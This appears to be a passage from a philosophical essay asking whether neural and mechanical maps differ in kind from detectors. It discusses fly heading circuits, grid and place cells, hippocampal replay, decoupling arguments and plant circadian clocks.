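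In 2019, Green and colleagues reported that tethered flies will walk a long way in a constant direction. When the experimenters artificially rotated the bump, the flies slowed down and turned in the direction that would bring it back to its earlier position, although they had not gone off course. In 2024, Mussells Pires and colleagues described another set of neurons, whose activity varies with the direction in which the fly is trying to walk. By shining light on particular neurons in this set, the experimenters could choose the direction in which a fly walked. Both these neurons and the heading neurons connect to a third set, which helps to steer the fly and whose cells respond to combinations of heading and goal.

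This circuit is like the fan that compared an indoor strip with an outdoor one. The steering neurons respond to a relation between two states, roughly "further clockwise than". That relation matches one between two directions, and the fly walks the right way because of the match. The circuit seems to meet Shea's standard for a map as well as looser ones. It also consists entirely of tuned neurons, so something made of detectors can still be a map.

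### Rings and doughnuts in mammals

Mammals have head-direction cells, each of which fires most when the head points a certain way. In 2019 Chaudhuri and colleagues took recordings of many such cells in mice and treated the activity at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per cell. The points formed a ring, even though the cells aren't physically arranged in one. The researchers could find the ring without knowing where the mice were facing.

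One would expect a ring during waking, since the eight overlapping neurons also form one, even though they aren't connected to one another. But the ring was still there during REM sleep, when the mice weren't turning their heads. Changes in head direction can't have confined the activity to a ring then, so something inside the brain presumably did.

The activity of grid cells has a more surprising shape. Each of these cells fires at many places, spaced in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2022 Gardner and colleagues recorded hundreds of them at once in rats and found that the activity of cells with the same spacing lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. A torus makes sense because the pattern repeats in two directions. When a rat walks far enough in either direction, the cells return to the activity they started with, just as an ant crawling round a doughnut can return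 to its starting point by either of two routes. The torus kept its shape when the rats moved to a different environment and when they slept.

Each point on the torus corresponds to many places, so one group of grid cells can't specify where the rat is. Several groups with different spacings can do better. Along a straight track, if one pattern repeats every 30 cm and another every 40 cm, their combination repeats only every 120 cm.

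These recordings show that the brain maintains a structure that matches the world, even when the world isn't currently imposing it. But neither study altered the structure to see whether the animals would get lost, so the evidence that the brain exploits it is weaker than in the fly. Studies that find rings and curves inside language models often lack this kind of test too.

### Have neuroscientists observed neural maps?

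Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue that neural representations are no longer just theoretical posits. They think experiments have settled the dispute about representations, just as better stains and microscopes settled whether nerve fibres form a continuous network or consist of separate cells. On their account, a sensory signal is a representation if it carries information about something outside the system, similar signals go with similar external states, and the system uses the signals to guide its behaviour. They think neuroscientists have repeatedly found signals that meet all three conditions.

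Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, describes two of the experiments they rely on. In one, experimenters electrically stimulated clusters of rhesus monkey neurons tuned to a direction of motion, and the monkeys made more eye movements in that direction. In the other, surgeons removed part of the motor cortex. The more white matter they removed, the worse the monkeys became at reaching for and grasping food.

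Both experiments show that the neurons contribute to behaviour, but neither shows that the brain has a map. Stimulating one of eight separate detectors would also bias a monkey towards that detector's direction, and removing more of them would do more damage. Thomson and Piccinini's conditions are too weak to distinguish a map from a set of detectors. Overlapping detectors automatically produce similar signals for similar states, and the last condition requires only that the system use the signals, not that it use the similarities among them.

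Drayson doubts that "observed" is the right word even for representations in general. An electrode measures changes in a neuron's voltage fairly directly. To call those changes a representation, one has to apply conditions like Thomson and Piccinini's, which come from a theory of what representations are. Similarly, someone who sees puddles can infer that it has rained without having observed the rain. This seems right, but the inference from voltage changes to representations may still be a good one, and Drayson accepts that the experiments may support representational theories.

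Facchin's objection applies specifically to maps. He argues that no one has observed a structural representation in the brain, because nothing there has parts of the right kind. By his definition, a map's parts must all exist together, each must stand for one thing, and the match between the map and what it represents must help the system succeed.

The layout of the cortex is an obvious candidate, because touch signals from neighbouring parts of the body mostly arrive at neighbouring patches of the somatosensory cortex. But Facchin points out that moving the neurons while keeping all their connections would leave behaviour the same. He also cites a 2016 experiment in which Hartmann, Thomson and colleagues fitted rats with infrared sensors wired to this part of the brain. Rats whose wiring ignored the layout of the body took longer to learn to tell infrared lights apart, but they ended up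 doing as well as the others. Facchin is surely right that the position of neurons isn't what matters here.

The two remaining candidates are the individual neurons and the patterns of activity across the population, and Facchin thinks each fails for a different reason. The neurons all exist at once, but each responds to many things. Cells in the visual area MT, for instance, respond to a moving object's speed, size and position as well as its direction. Burnston (2021) similarly argues that the responses of some populations are too complex for anyone to assign separate contents to separate parts. The patterns of activity may match directions one to one, as they did in the eight-neuron example. But a population can be in only one pattern at a time, and according to Facchin, a set of merely possible patterns isn't a component of any mechanism.

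This is a serious difficulty for anyone who calls a ring of possible patterns a map without saying more, but it is less serious in the fly's case. The slices of the ellipsoid body all exist at once, as do the connections that move the bump to the next slice rather than the opposite one. When the fly is walking somewhere, its heading and goal signals are also present together, and other neurons respond to the difference between them. Facchin allows that a relation such as one neuron's tending to activate another can affect behaviour in a way that mere position doesn't. He then relies on the point that neurons respond to too many things, but this has less force against the fly's ring, where the bump varies with heading whether its position comes from a landmark or from the fly's own movements.

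## Is use in the target's absence what separates maps from detectors?

People use maps to plan trips to cities they have never seen, but a smoke alarm can't do anything similar for a fire in another city. Philosophers often treat decoupling as the mark of a genuine representation. A vehicle is decoupled when it is used while it, or the whole system, has no causal contact with the target. If maps can be decoupled and detectors can't, this could be the difference in kind between them.

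### Why absence seems to call for representation

In the early 1990s, some philosophers argued that cognitive science could do without representations, citing the success of simple robots that coped with their surroundings just by reacting to them. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, replied that these robots had faced only problems in which the surroundings supplied a suitable signal. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if its target is absent, or is abstract in the sense that its signals are too varied to react to directly. Facchin, in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, gives the pope's belongings as an example of an abstract target, since his ring and his robes look nothing alike.

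One of Clark and Toribio's examples concerns macaques. A macaque that grooms a high-ranking female can usually count on her support in a fight. Other macaques avoid fighting one they have seen grooming such a female, even long after the grooming has stopped. It seems that something inside them must stand in for what they saw. Clark and Toribio claimed only that nobody had yet provided another explanation, not that none was possible.

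Facchin replies that the surroundings often contain plenty of information about an absent target. A traveller who lands at Malpensa airport, about 60 km from Milan cathedral, can get there on a first visit by following signs, reading the metro map and asking people. This seems right about the traveller, but it helps less with the macaques if nothing about a rival's appearance shows whom it has groomed. Even then, the macaques may not need a map. A switch for each rival would be enough, if it turned on when a macaque saw that rival groom a powerful female and then stayed on. So even if an animal needs some inner record to deal with an absent target, that record doesn't need any useful structure.

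Rick Grush's theory of emulators describes an inner stand-in that does have useful structure. An emulator is a circuit that responds to a motor command as the body would. Suppose someone is reaching for a cup, and the hand is 10 cm along its path when the brain sends a command that should move it another 2 cm. The emulator receives a copy of the command and predicts 12 cm. Signals from the arm then put the hand at 13 cm. The brain corrects its prediction by some fraction K of the difference:

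estimate = 12 + K(13 − 12).

If K is 0.25, the estimate is 12.25 cm. In this method, which engineers call Kalman filtering, K is smaller when the incoming signals are less reliable. If K is 0, signals from the arm don't affect the estimate, and the emulator can simulate a reach that the person only imagines by using each prediction as the starting point for the next.

### Weak and strong decoupling

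In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) defines two degrees of decoupling. A vehicle is weakly decoupled when it guides action while no causal chain connects the target to either the vehicle or its consumer. It is strongly decoupled when it guides action while the target has no causal contact with the system as a whole. Gładziejewski requires only that a representation be capable of weak decoupling, so a map still counts as a representation when its user reaches the street it shows.

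He adds this requirement partly to exclude keys. A key opens a door only if its shape fits the lock, but nobody thinks that a key represents a lock. A key works by touching the lock, so it isn't even weakly decoupled.

Ramsey's toy car, which steers by an S-shaped groove, is Gładziejewski's example of weak decoupling. The road turns the car's wheels, but the road's bends don't act on the groove or the steering. The car isn't strongly decoupled, because the groove is useful only while the car is on the road. For strong decoupling, Gładziejewski imagines a car that carries a miniature of itself, miniature tracks and a set of miniature grooves. Before setting off, the car tries each groove in the miniature on a copy of the track, then cuts its full-sized groove to match the one that worked best.

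Ramsey can't require strong decoupling for maps, because the original toy car, one of his main examples of a map, is never strongly decoupled. Morgan goes further and says that the groove can't be used "offline" in any sense, since it works only through the car's motion. He and Gładziejewski seem to disagree mostly about what counts as offline.

Weak decoupling has the opposite problem, because some detectors meet it. Certain bacteria contain magnetosomes, which respond to magnetic north. Where these bacteria live, magnetic north is a reliable guide to the oxygen-free water they thrive in. The water doesn't act on the magnetosomes or on whatever they steer. A bacterium that hasn't yet reached the water may have no contact with it, and then even strong decoupling doesn't exclude the magnetosome. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, who discuss this example, still count magnetosomes as detectors, because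 they only react to the surroundings in a useful way.

### Control from within

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski therefore put more weight on where control comes from. They compare two people crossing a city. One has walked the route many times and simply reacts to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows satellite navigation. They say the city controls the first walker, while the second walker's choices depend on what happens inside the navigation system, even though the system also has to track the walker's location.

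This isn't quite enough to separate the two, because the first walker also depends on something inside her. She turns left at the church only because she has learned to turn there. And the navigation system reacts to the walker's position much as she reacts to the church. The two differ more clearly in where the order of the turns comes from. The first walker needs only a separate habit for each landmark, because the layout of the city puts the landmarks in the right order. The navigation system can compute that a right turn follows the left one before the walker has reached either.

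Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also imagine a system with no senses, whose inner states keep changing in step with its surroundings. From outside it might look like a thermostat, since it always does the right thing at the right time. But nothing outside affects its inner states, so its success must depend on the similarity between the inner and outer processes. They accept that nothing real could work like this for long, because its uncorrected mistakes would add up, just as a clock that loses 20 minutes a day is an hour late after three days. Real systems would also need detectors to correct the inner process from time to time.

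Gładziejewski and Miłkowski hold that use in the target's absence requires more than a lack of contact with the target. The vehicle must change through a process that the system controls, the system must use the result, and the system's success must depend on how closely the process resembles what would happen in the world. The rat may meet these conditions when its place cells fire in sequence before it sets off. Most of the supposed counterexamples don't obviously meet all three.

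### Lingering, reacting to absence, and simulating

A system can do at least three things when its target is absent, and only the third uses a map. A state may linger after its cause has gone, as the macaque's switch would. The system may act because something is missing, as a lift door closes when nothing blocks its sensor. Or the system may simulate the target, passing through states whose order and timing match the target's without the target driving them.

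Facchin argues that detectors can be decoupled too, and several of his examples are robots. One of them, the DidaBot, gathers scattered cubes into clusters. It has proximity sensors on its sides but can't sense what is directly in front of it, so it pushes along any cube it drives into. When a sensor responds to another cube at the side, the wheels on that side speed up and the others slow down, so the robot turns away and leaves the first cube near the second. Facchin points out that the robot keeps pushing only while its sensors have no contact with any cube, and he counts this as weak decoupling.

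The robot's pushing is a reaction to the cube's absence. But a silent sensor still carries information, because its silence makes it more probable that there is no cube beside the robot. If the sensor detects whether a cube is there, it is in contact with its target the whole time, whether the cube is present or absent. If silence were enough for decoupling, every smoke alarm would be decoupled whenever it was quiet.

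Facchin's next robot has to keep a moving object in view. Inman Harvey and colleagues produced its control network by artificial evolution, keeping the versions that did best. The object is often out of sight, and the robot then has no contact with it. One unit in the network receives signals from a touch sensor and feeds its output back to itself. Because the network is noisy, the unit can build up activity without any outside signal, which makes the robot turn on the spot until it finds the object. Facchin concludes that a detector can start an action from within, towards a target that the whole system has no contact with.

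This is a good objection to the view that control from within is enough to make something a map. But the unit's activity doesn't match anything about the object, since the robot would turn the same way if the object had gone left instead of right. The unit isn't detecting the object either, because its activity doesn't make any position of the object more probable. The robot would be simulating if it used the object's last known movement. For example, if the object passed behind a wall while moving at 10° per second, the robot could turn 30° in three seconds and be facing the right way when the object came out.

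Simon Bovet's robot comes closer. It has a small network for each sense and for its motors. Each network compares the signal it receives with the signal predicted from the other networks' activity. When the robot moves forward, for instance, the predicted visual signal is an expanding scene. Differences between the predicted and actual signals drive the motors. The robot starts each trial in a T-shaped maze with no contact with the reward, and a built-in mismatch in the network for its battery level sets it moving. It learns to rely on a tactile cue that indicates which way to turn.

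Facchin thinks the robot meets all four of Gładziejewski's conditions for a representation: it matches its target in structure, guides action, can be decoupled, and can detect its own errors. But on Facchin's description, different parts of the robot make it decoupled and make it like a map. The low battery makes the robot move because something is missing. The expectations have a useful structure, but each goes with what the robot is currently sensing or doing. To simulate the maze, the robot would have to use one expectation to produce the next, so it could run through a left turn and a right turn before making either.

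### An alarm for fumes it never touches

Facchin's most effective example is an imaginary smoke alarm. Suppose that fires in a building produce toxic fumes as well as smoke. The smoke rises and sets off the alarm on the ceiling. The fumes stay near the floor after the fire is out, and the alarm can't detect them. An engineer adds a capacitor, a component that stores electrical energy, between the alarm's switch and its bell. The capacitor charges while the fire burns and then slowly discharges, which keeps the bell ringing. A longer fire produces more charge and more fumes, so the charge indicates the amount of fumes even though neither affects the other.

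The speed at which the charge falls also matters, even though the charge looks like a lingering state. Suppose a short fire leaves 100 units each of fumes and charge, and a long fire leaves 200 of each. A fan clears the fumes, and both the fumes and the charge halve every 10 minutes. The air is safe at 25 units of fumes, and the bell stops at 25 units of charge. Someone then installs a stronger fan, which halves the fumes every 5 minutes.

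| Fire | Bell stops after | Air safe with old fan | Air safe with new fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 min | 20 min | 10 min |
| Long | 30 min | 30 min | 15 min |

With the old fan, the bell stops at the right time after either fire, but with the new fan it rings for twice as long as it should until someone fits a capacitor that discharges twice as fast. So the alarm depends on a match between two processes, and by Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's causal standard it exploits that match. They could say that while the fire is burning, the capacitor is only an indirect detector, since they allow for detectors that share a cause with their targets. But once the fire is out, nothing outside the alarm drives the discharge. The capacitor is then simulating the fumes, though very simply, with a single quantity that can only fall.

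Facchin also shows how the alarm could correct itself. The first switch starts a timer, and a bimetallic strip stops the timer if the room heats up. If the room hasn't heated up when the timer runs out, there was probably no fire, and a second switch turns the bell off. With this addition, the capacitor meets all four conditions. But Facchin thinks it is still obviously just a battery for the bell, and takes this as a reason to doubt that the conditions pick out representations at all.

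### Leaves that turn before sunrise

Morgan's main example is *Lavatera cretica*, a plant whose circadian clock turns its leaves towards the coming sunrise even after days in the dark. *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in laboratories, also uses its clock to prepare chemical defences against leaf-eating insects, even when it has had no sunlight. *Turning heads* (Vandenbrink, Brown and colleagues, 2014) describes how young sunflower heads follow the sun from east to west by day and turn back to the east at night, before dawn.

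A lingering state couldn't explain this, because a sunflower head that kept its last position would still face west in the morning. *Lavatera* isn't just reacting to the lack of light either, since darkness is the same at midnight as at 5 a.m. Its clock has to pass through the night's stages at the right speed, and after the first night it has no new sunrise to reset it. This is simulation, and no sunlight reaches any part of the plant while it happens.

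If so, simulation doesn't separate maps from detectors in Morgan's sense of "detector", since circadian clocks also meet Dretske's conditions.

But in the dark, each state of the plant's clock produces the next, whereas a thermostat's strip goes through its states in the right order only because the temperatures come in that order. If someone rearranged the clock's states, the leaves would turn at the wrong time. Simulation is therefore good evidence that a system relies on the order of its states, but it isn't necessary for a map. The fan that compared an indoor strip with an outdoor one used a relation between its states while both strips were in contact with the air.

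### Detectors at work in imagination

Morgan also argues that nothing in the idea of a detector prevents it from working without its target. Cells in the early visual cortex, which contains the best-known edge detectors, seem to become active when people merely imagine seeing something. Researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks in the 1980s allowed for this kind of activity. David Rumelhart and colleagues suggested in 1986 that people plan with the help of a network that takes in an intended action and settles into a prediction of its result.

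If an edge cell's only job were to detect edges in front of the eyes, its firing during imagery would be an error. It seems better to say that the cell has a different job in imagination, just as the dot on a phone's map had one job in a reminder and another in finding a route. Whether the cell takes part in a simulation depends on what other cells are doing. When someone imagines a cube slowly turning, cells tuned to successive angles presumably have to fire in the order in which a real edge would pass through those angles. The simulation would then be the whole process rather than any single cell's firing.

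### Is the real line between minds and everything else?

Morgan thinks that people see a difference in kind between maps and detectors because they confuse it with the difference between mental and non-mental representation. They picture maps in the head as the mental models that people use to remember a holiday, plan a journey or count the windows of their flat while abroad, and a detector as a single cell responding to a line. The word "stand-in" adds to the confusion. Andy Clark uses it for something that a system can use in the target's absence, whereas Ramsey uses it for something that helps a system succeed by sharing the target's structure. The toy car's groove is a stand-in only in Ramsey's sense.

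The plants matter to Morgan because they have both features, structure and use in the target's absence, but presumably no memories, plans or mental images. Morgan says maps may make sophisticated thought possible, but only in the way that atoms do. Ramsey could accept much of this, since he has told Morgan that plant clocks might count as structural representations and he never claimed that maps occur only in minds.

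Requiring a freer kind of simulation doesn't seem to save the link between decoupling and minds. The requirement would exclude the clock in *Lavatera*, which runs through one fixed cycle at roughly the speed of the real one and can't skip ahead to next week or compare two possible mornings. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that maps differ in how far they can work apart from their surroundings, and they expect human thought to be near the most independent end of that range. Clark and Toribio also describe a continuum of degrees and types of representation. But Gładziejewski's car with the miniature inside it can compare alternatives before it moves, and it doesn't seem to have a mind either. Morgan seems right that use in the target's absence won't explain what makes a representation mental, and doesn't claim to know what would.

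That is a separate question from whether maps and detectors differ in kind. A plant's clock could rely on the order of its states, and a thermostat with a look-up table could work without any such order, though neither has a mind.

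## Do animals use the hippocampal map for places they are not in?

Philosophers who defend maps often point to the place cells in the rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for navigation and for remembering events. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in one spot, called its place field. If a rat uses these cells to choose its route before it sets off, as Shea supposes, then a real animal uses a map of places it is not in.

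A single place cell looks like a detector of one spot, but the pattern of joint firing across cells is more like a map. Suppose four cells have fields 50 cm wide, centred 20 cm apart along a corridor. Neighbouring fields overlap by 30 cm, fields two places apart overlap by 10 cm, and the first and last do not overlap. As a rat runs down the corridor, cells with closer fields fire together over a longer stretch, so someone with only a record of the firing could work out the order of the fields.

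While the rat is running, though, overlapping fields are enough to produce this pattern, just as overlapping tuning was enough in the motor cortex. Better evidence comes from the cells' activity when the rat is outside their fields. Researchers record many cells while a rat explores and use the recordings to build a decoder, a program that estimates the rat's location from the cells' activity. If the decoded location then moves across the maze while the rat stands still, the cells are firing roughly as they would if the rat were making that journey.

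### Sequences that run ahead of the rat

Johnson and Redish (2007), in *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal*, trained rats in a maze with a series of T-junctions. The rats sometimes stopped at a junction and looked around before turning. During these pauses, the location decoded from their hippocampal activity swept ahead of them down the available paths. In one example, the clearest part of the sweep took about 160 milliseconds. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, later found hippocampal activity that alternated between representing two upcoming paths at 8 Hz.

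It is hard to tell whether such activity at a junction is related to a goal. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, therefore used an open arena, 2 m square, with 36 wells that could hold liquid chocolate. Each of their four rats had to find chocolate in an unpredictable well and then return to a home well for more. The home well changed each day. The unpredictable well was different on each of the day's first 19 trials, so every trip home in those trials started from a new place and ended at that day's goal.

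The researchers recorded up to 250 cells at once and found 2,028 sequences while the rats were still. The sequences lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 cm and 2 m. When the rat was away from home, they were more likely to end at the home well than anywhere else. They also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, even on the new trips. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, they matched the path to that place instead. The rats didn't tend to be facing the way they were about to go, so the sequences weren't simply a response to what was in front of them.

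Other activity seems to point towards a goal while the rat is moving, when the hippocampus has a rhythm called theta, of roughly 6 to 12 cycles per second. In each cycle, the location decoded from hippocampal activity can sweep away from the animal. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, analysed 137,651 of these sweeps from five rats in a maze of platforms. A rat waited on one platform until two neighbouring platforms rose, then stepped onto one of them, so it often couldn't head straight for the goal. The sweeps pointed towards the remembered goal more consistently than in the direction the rat was moving or facing, and did so more strongly before correct choices than before wrong ones.

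This conflicts with the earlier *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples*, which reported that learned goals appeared in activity during pauses but not in goal-directed theta sequences. Yu and colleagues' result also doesn't show that the sweeps caused the better choices. The direction of a sweep didn't predict which way the rat moved next, and a rat that remembers the goal well may have better-aimed sweeps and make better choices without using the sweeps to choose.

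### Planning a route or storing a memory

Neuroscientists call the fast sequences during rest and pauses "replay" because many repeat the order in which cells fired on an earlier journey. *Replay and representation dynamics in the hippocampus of freely flying bats* describes similar compressed sequences outside rodents, in six Egyptian fruit bats resting between flights. Replay often coincides with sharp-wave ripples, short bursts of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus.

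A sequence that ends where a rat goes next might be part of a plan, or it might help to preserve the memory of a useful place, which the rat then visits for other reasons. *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan for subsequent choice* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021) describes a task designed to tell these apart. Four rats worked in a maze with eight outer arms, only one of which gave a large reward. After a rat had collected between 4 and 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice, the rat had to keep its nose in a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan.

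In each rat, between 35% and 47% of ripples came with hippocampal activity representing a part of the maze the rat wasn't in. But replaying an arm didn't make the rat more or less likely to go there next. Rats were more likely to replay arms that had reliably given rewards in the past, even after the rewards stopped, and places they hadn't visited recently. Gillespie and colleagues concluded that replay helps store and update memories and doesn't directly guide the next choice.

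Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning*, four rats learned to avoid maze arms where they had received shocks, and most replay occurred at the main reward site between trials, not at the point of choice. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* presents a model that reproduces many findings about replay without assuming that its function is to improve choices.

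But replay may support both planning and memory preservation. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had taken less often recently. The rat studies also used tasks with different demands. Once Gillespie's rats had found the rewarded arm, they could do well just by going back to it, whereas Pfeiffer and Foster's rats had to get home from a new starting point each time.

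An animal that stores a memory of a distant place is also using its map for a place it is not in. If replay strengthens the links between cells for neighbouring places, a sequence in the wrong order would strengthen the wrong links. *Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* develops a related theory, in which replay builds a map that later guides the animal home from wherever it is. So although Gillespie's findings count against Shea's suggestion that a rat picks a route by comparing sequences just before it leaves, they don't show that the rat uses its map only for the place it is in.

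### Rewarding rats for activity about distant places

Replay might be involuntary, as dreams are. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) tested whether rats could produce activity for distant places in pursuit of a goal. Each rat ran on a spherical treadmill to reach visible goals in a virtual arena, while a computer learned to decode its location from its hippocampal activity. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill, so running no longer moved the rat through the arena. In one task, the computer instead kept moving the rat to the location it decoded. In another, the rat stayed at the centre of the arena and had to use its hippocampal activity to move an object to a goal and keep it there.

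Three rats succeeded at both tasks, and a fourth failed at both. Reaching a goal took 15.1 seconds on average through brain activity, compared with 6.9 seconds by running. When the researchers shuffled the record of which cell had fired each spike, or which goal had been in place on each trial, the simulated performance was much worse. The rats therefore weren't succeeding just by raising their overall activity or by wandering through the map at random. In the object task, rats went at least 8 seconds without moving the treadmill 38 times, and in 34 of those periods they guided the object to the goal or held it there.

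This is strong evidence that a rat can activate the pattern for a place without being there. It is weaker evidence that the rat's brain uses relations among the patterns, because a computer turned the patterns into movement. The computer had learned from examples which pattern went with which place, and it could have done so even if patterns for neighbouring places had been no more alike than patterns for distant ones.

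Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, used no virtual scenery. They rewarded six rats for hippocampal activity that represented the far end of one arm of a maze, which the rats couldn't see from where they stood. This activity became about twice as common as in sessions that rewarded the rats for turning their heads. But only 1% to 4% of the rewarded patterns ran down the arm in order, while 65% to 75% either represented only the target or jumped straight to it. A jump requires only that the cells for the target become active, and doesn't depend on how the target is connected to other places. So a rat can use place cells for a place it is not in without using the map's structure.

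### Interfering with ripples and place cells

Experimenters can detect a ripple as it begins and interrupt it with an electrical pulse. Pfeiffer and Foster summarise earlier experiments of this kind, which found that ripples during sleep play a role in learning. Waking ripples mattered for working memory, which keeps track of recent events, but not for reference memory, which holds what stays the same from trial to trial. More recently, *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* reports that disrupting ripples after a learning session interfered with four rats' unusually fast learning of new associations.

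These experiments are hard to interpret as tests of the map. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) found that replay can occur without ripples, so a method triggered by ripples will miss some of it. A pulse also interrupts a sequence without reordering its places. If the animal then makes more errors, that doesn't show which features of the map it had been using.

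*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) reports a more selective intervention. Mice with their heads held still ran along a virtual track 2 m long. To get sugar water, they had to wait in a reward zone for 3 seconds and lick at least three times. The researchers had made the mice's hippocampal neurons sensitive to light, so they could activate the cells with fields in the reward zone while a mouse was still in the middle of the track. Only about 15 of these cells responded in an average session, but the mice licked more there than they had before. Activating neurons that weren't place cells didn't have this effect, even though more neurons responded.

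So place cells do affect where a mouse acts. But stimulating a detector wired to licking would have had the same effect, just as stimulating the frog's fly cell with an electrode makes the frog snap its tongue. The mice also weren't using the reward-zone cells to plan, since they behaved as if they were already in the reward zone. To plan with place cells, a brain has to distinguish being at a place from considering it.

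The results of activating cells for the start of the track are more suggestive. Mice then ran past the reward zone more often than when the researchers activated reward-zone cells. Perhaps their brains registered a position too near the start, and they used the distance from there to the reward zone to decide how far to run. However, in some trials the mice stopped in the right zone and failed to lick in time, which this explanation doesn't predict. The stimulation also suppressed some other place cells, so the mice may just have had a poorer signal of where they were.

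### Distorting the map by degrees

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe an experiment that would test their view directly. A rat would learn a maze, and experimenters would then alter the pattern of joint firing among its place cells so that it matched the maze less well, by a chosen amount. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski predict that if the rat exploits the match, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion. Changing the maze to fit the distorted map should restore its performance. They add that more similarity helps only up to a point, because an overly detailed map takes too many resources to build and use.

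Even if they are right, the decline in performance might not look proportional. Suppose a rat always takes whichever of two paths is shorter on its map. Across mazes, the longer path ranges from barely longer to nearly twice as long, with every difference in between equally common. Now suppose experimenters stretch the shorter path on the rat's map and leave the longer one unchanged.

| Stretch on the map | Wrong choices | Average extra distance, as a share of the shorter path |
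|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 40% | 8% |

Doubling the distortion doubles the number of wrong choices but quadruples the extra distance. In any single maze, the rat performs perfectly until the distortion is large enough to change its choice. A test would therefore need many mazes or routes, and a measure of success chosen in advance, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski do not specify.

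The nearest result comes from Robinson and colleagues' mice. After the stimulation ended, many place cells fired in different locations than before. The further the peak in the distribution of place fields had moved from the reward zone, the less the mice licked there. The correlation was weak and accounted for about 12% of the variation across 41 sessions. The researchers also didn't control how far the fields moved. They measured where the fields were concentrated, not whether relations among the cells still matched relations among places. Having fewer cells for the reward zone could reduce licking even if each cell were a separate detector.

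Changing an animal's surroundings can distort its map by degrees. *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* reports that rats' place fields often stretched or shrank when experimenters changed the length or width of a familiar box. Grid cells' fields change shape too, and *New Approaches to 3D Vision* cites evidence that distortions near the edges of an enclosure affect spatial memory. But reshaping a box also changes what the animal sees, so its mistakes may not come from the map. *Distorted Grids as a Spatial Label and Metric* calls for tests that record the distortions and the animals' navigational errors together.

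Disease can also damage the map. Shipley, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted hippocampal replay is associated with reduced offline map stabilisation*, found that mice with an Alzheimer's-like condition had disrupted replay, less stable place cells and poorer memory in a maze. The condition may harm memory in other ways too, so the study does not isolate the effect of how well the map matches the maze.

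The choice of task would matter. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to an unchanging goal even when the hippocampus is not working. A rat with a badly distorted map might still find its food, which would wrongly suggest that the match was never useful. Moving the goal every day, as Pfeiffer and Foster did, would make this error less likely.

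### Could linked detectors explain the results?

Separate detectors could explain the extra licking in Robinson's mice. They could also explain the jumps in Coulter's rats, if the rats had some internal means of switching them on. They might even explain much of ordinary navigation. *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation* (Ormond and O'Keefe, 2022) reports that place cells' firing also depends on direction, and that the preferred directions converge near the goal. When the goal moved, the directions shifted towards it. A rat could follow such signals one place at a time, without activating cells for anywhere else.

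Pfeiffer and Foster's sequences are harder to explain in this way, because they connected places the rat wasn't in. Stored copies of earlier trips wouldn't easily explain them either, since many of the trips were new. Links between detectors could explain them. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory and the Cognitive Map* presents a model in which linked place cells and a memory of the goal together produce sequences towards the goal, including new routes across familiar ground, without stored journeys.

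But linked detectors of this sort would themselves be a map if the animal used their sequences to choose routes. Suppose someone rewired the links so that cells for distant places excited one another, while each cell still fired in its usual place as the animal ran. The sequences would then jump about the arena, and an animal that relied on them to choose a route would go wrong. Before the rewiring, then, the animal was exploiting a match between the links and the layout of the arena, which is what Shea requires of a map. The alternative to a map is that the links produce sequences that the rest of the brain doesn't use to choose routes.

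To rule that out, researchers would have to find the neurons that receive the sequences and learn what those neurons do with them. In the fruit fly, they have identified cells that compare the animal's heading with its goal and help steer it. Much less is known about the rat's hippocampus. According to *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior*, it is still largely unclear which pathways out of the hippocampus carry which information to guide memory-dependent behaviour.

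## If detectors shade into maps, does everything represent?

If linked place cells can make up a map, there may be no point at which detectors end and maps begin. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that maps represent and thermostats don't. If the two differ only by degree, it is hard to see why only the map should count as representing, and if the thermostat counts, perhaps the firing pin of a gun does too. The worry depends on two separate claims: that maps shade gradually into detectors, and that detectors shade gradually into things nobody would call representations.

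### More than one scale

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski close their article with four ways in which maps can differ in sophistication. The relations among a map's parts can be more or less complex, and so can the processes that operate on them. A map can also work more independently of its surroundings, and its consumers can respond more flexibly. It is more useful to compare maps with detectors by how much the processes depend on the relations than by how complex the processes are, because a complex process might not depend on the relations at all. A fifth scale for the comparison is the number of states.

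| Case | States | Relations among them | Reliance on the relations | Use without contact with the target | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil light | two | one difference | none | none | a driver, who can respond in many ways |
| Thermostat with a contact | a continuous range | order and spacing along a line | on order, not spacing | none | one switch |
| A plant's circadian clock | a continuous cycle | order and timing round a circle | high | for days | a few fixed routines |
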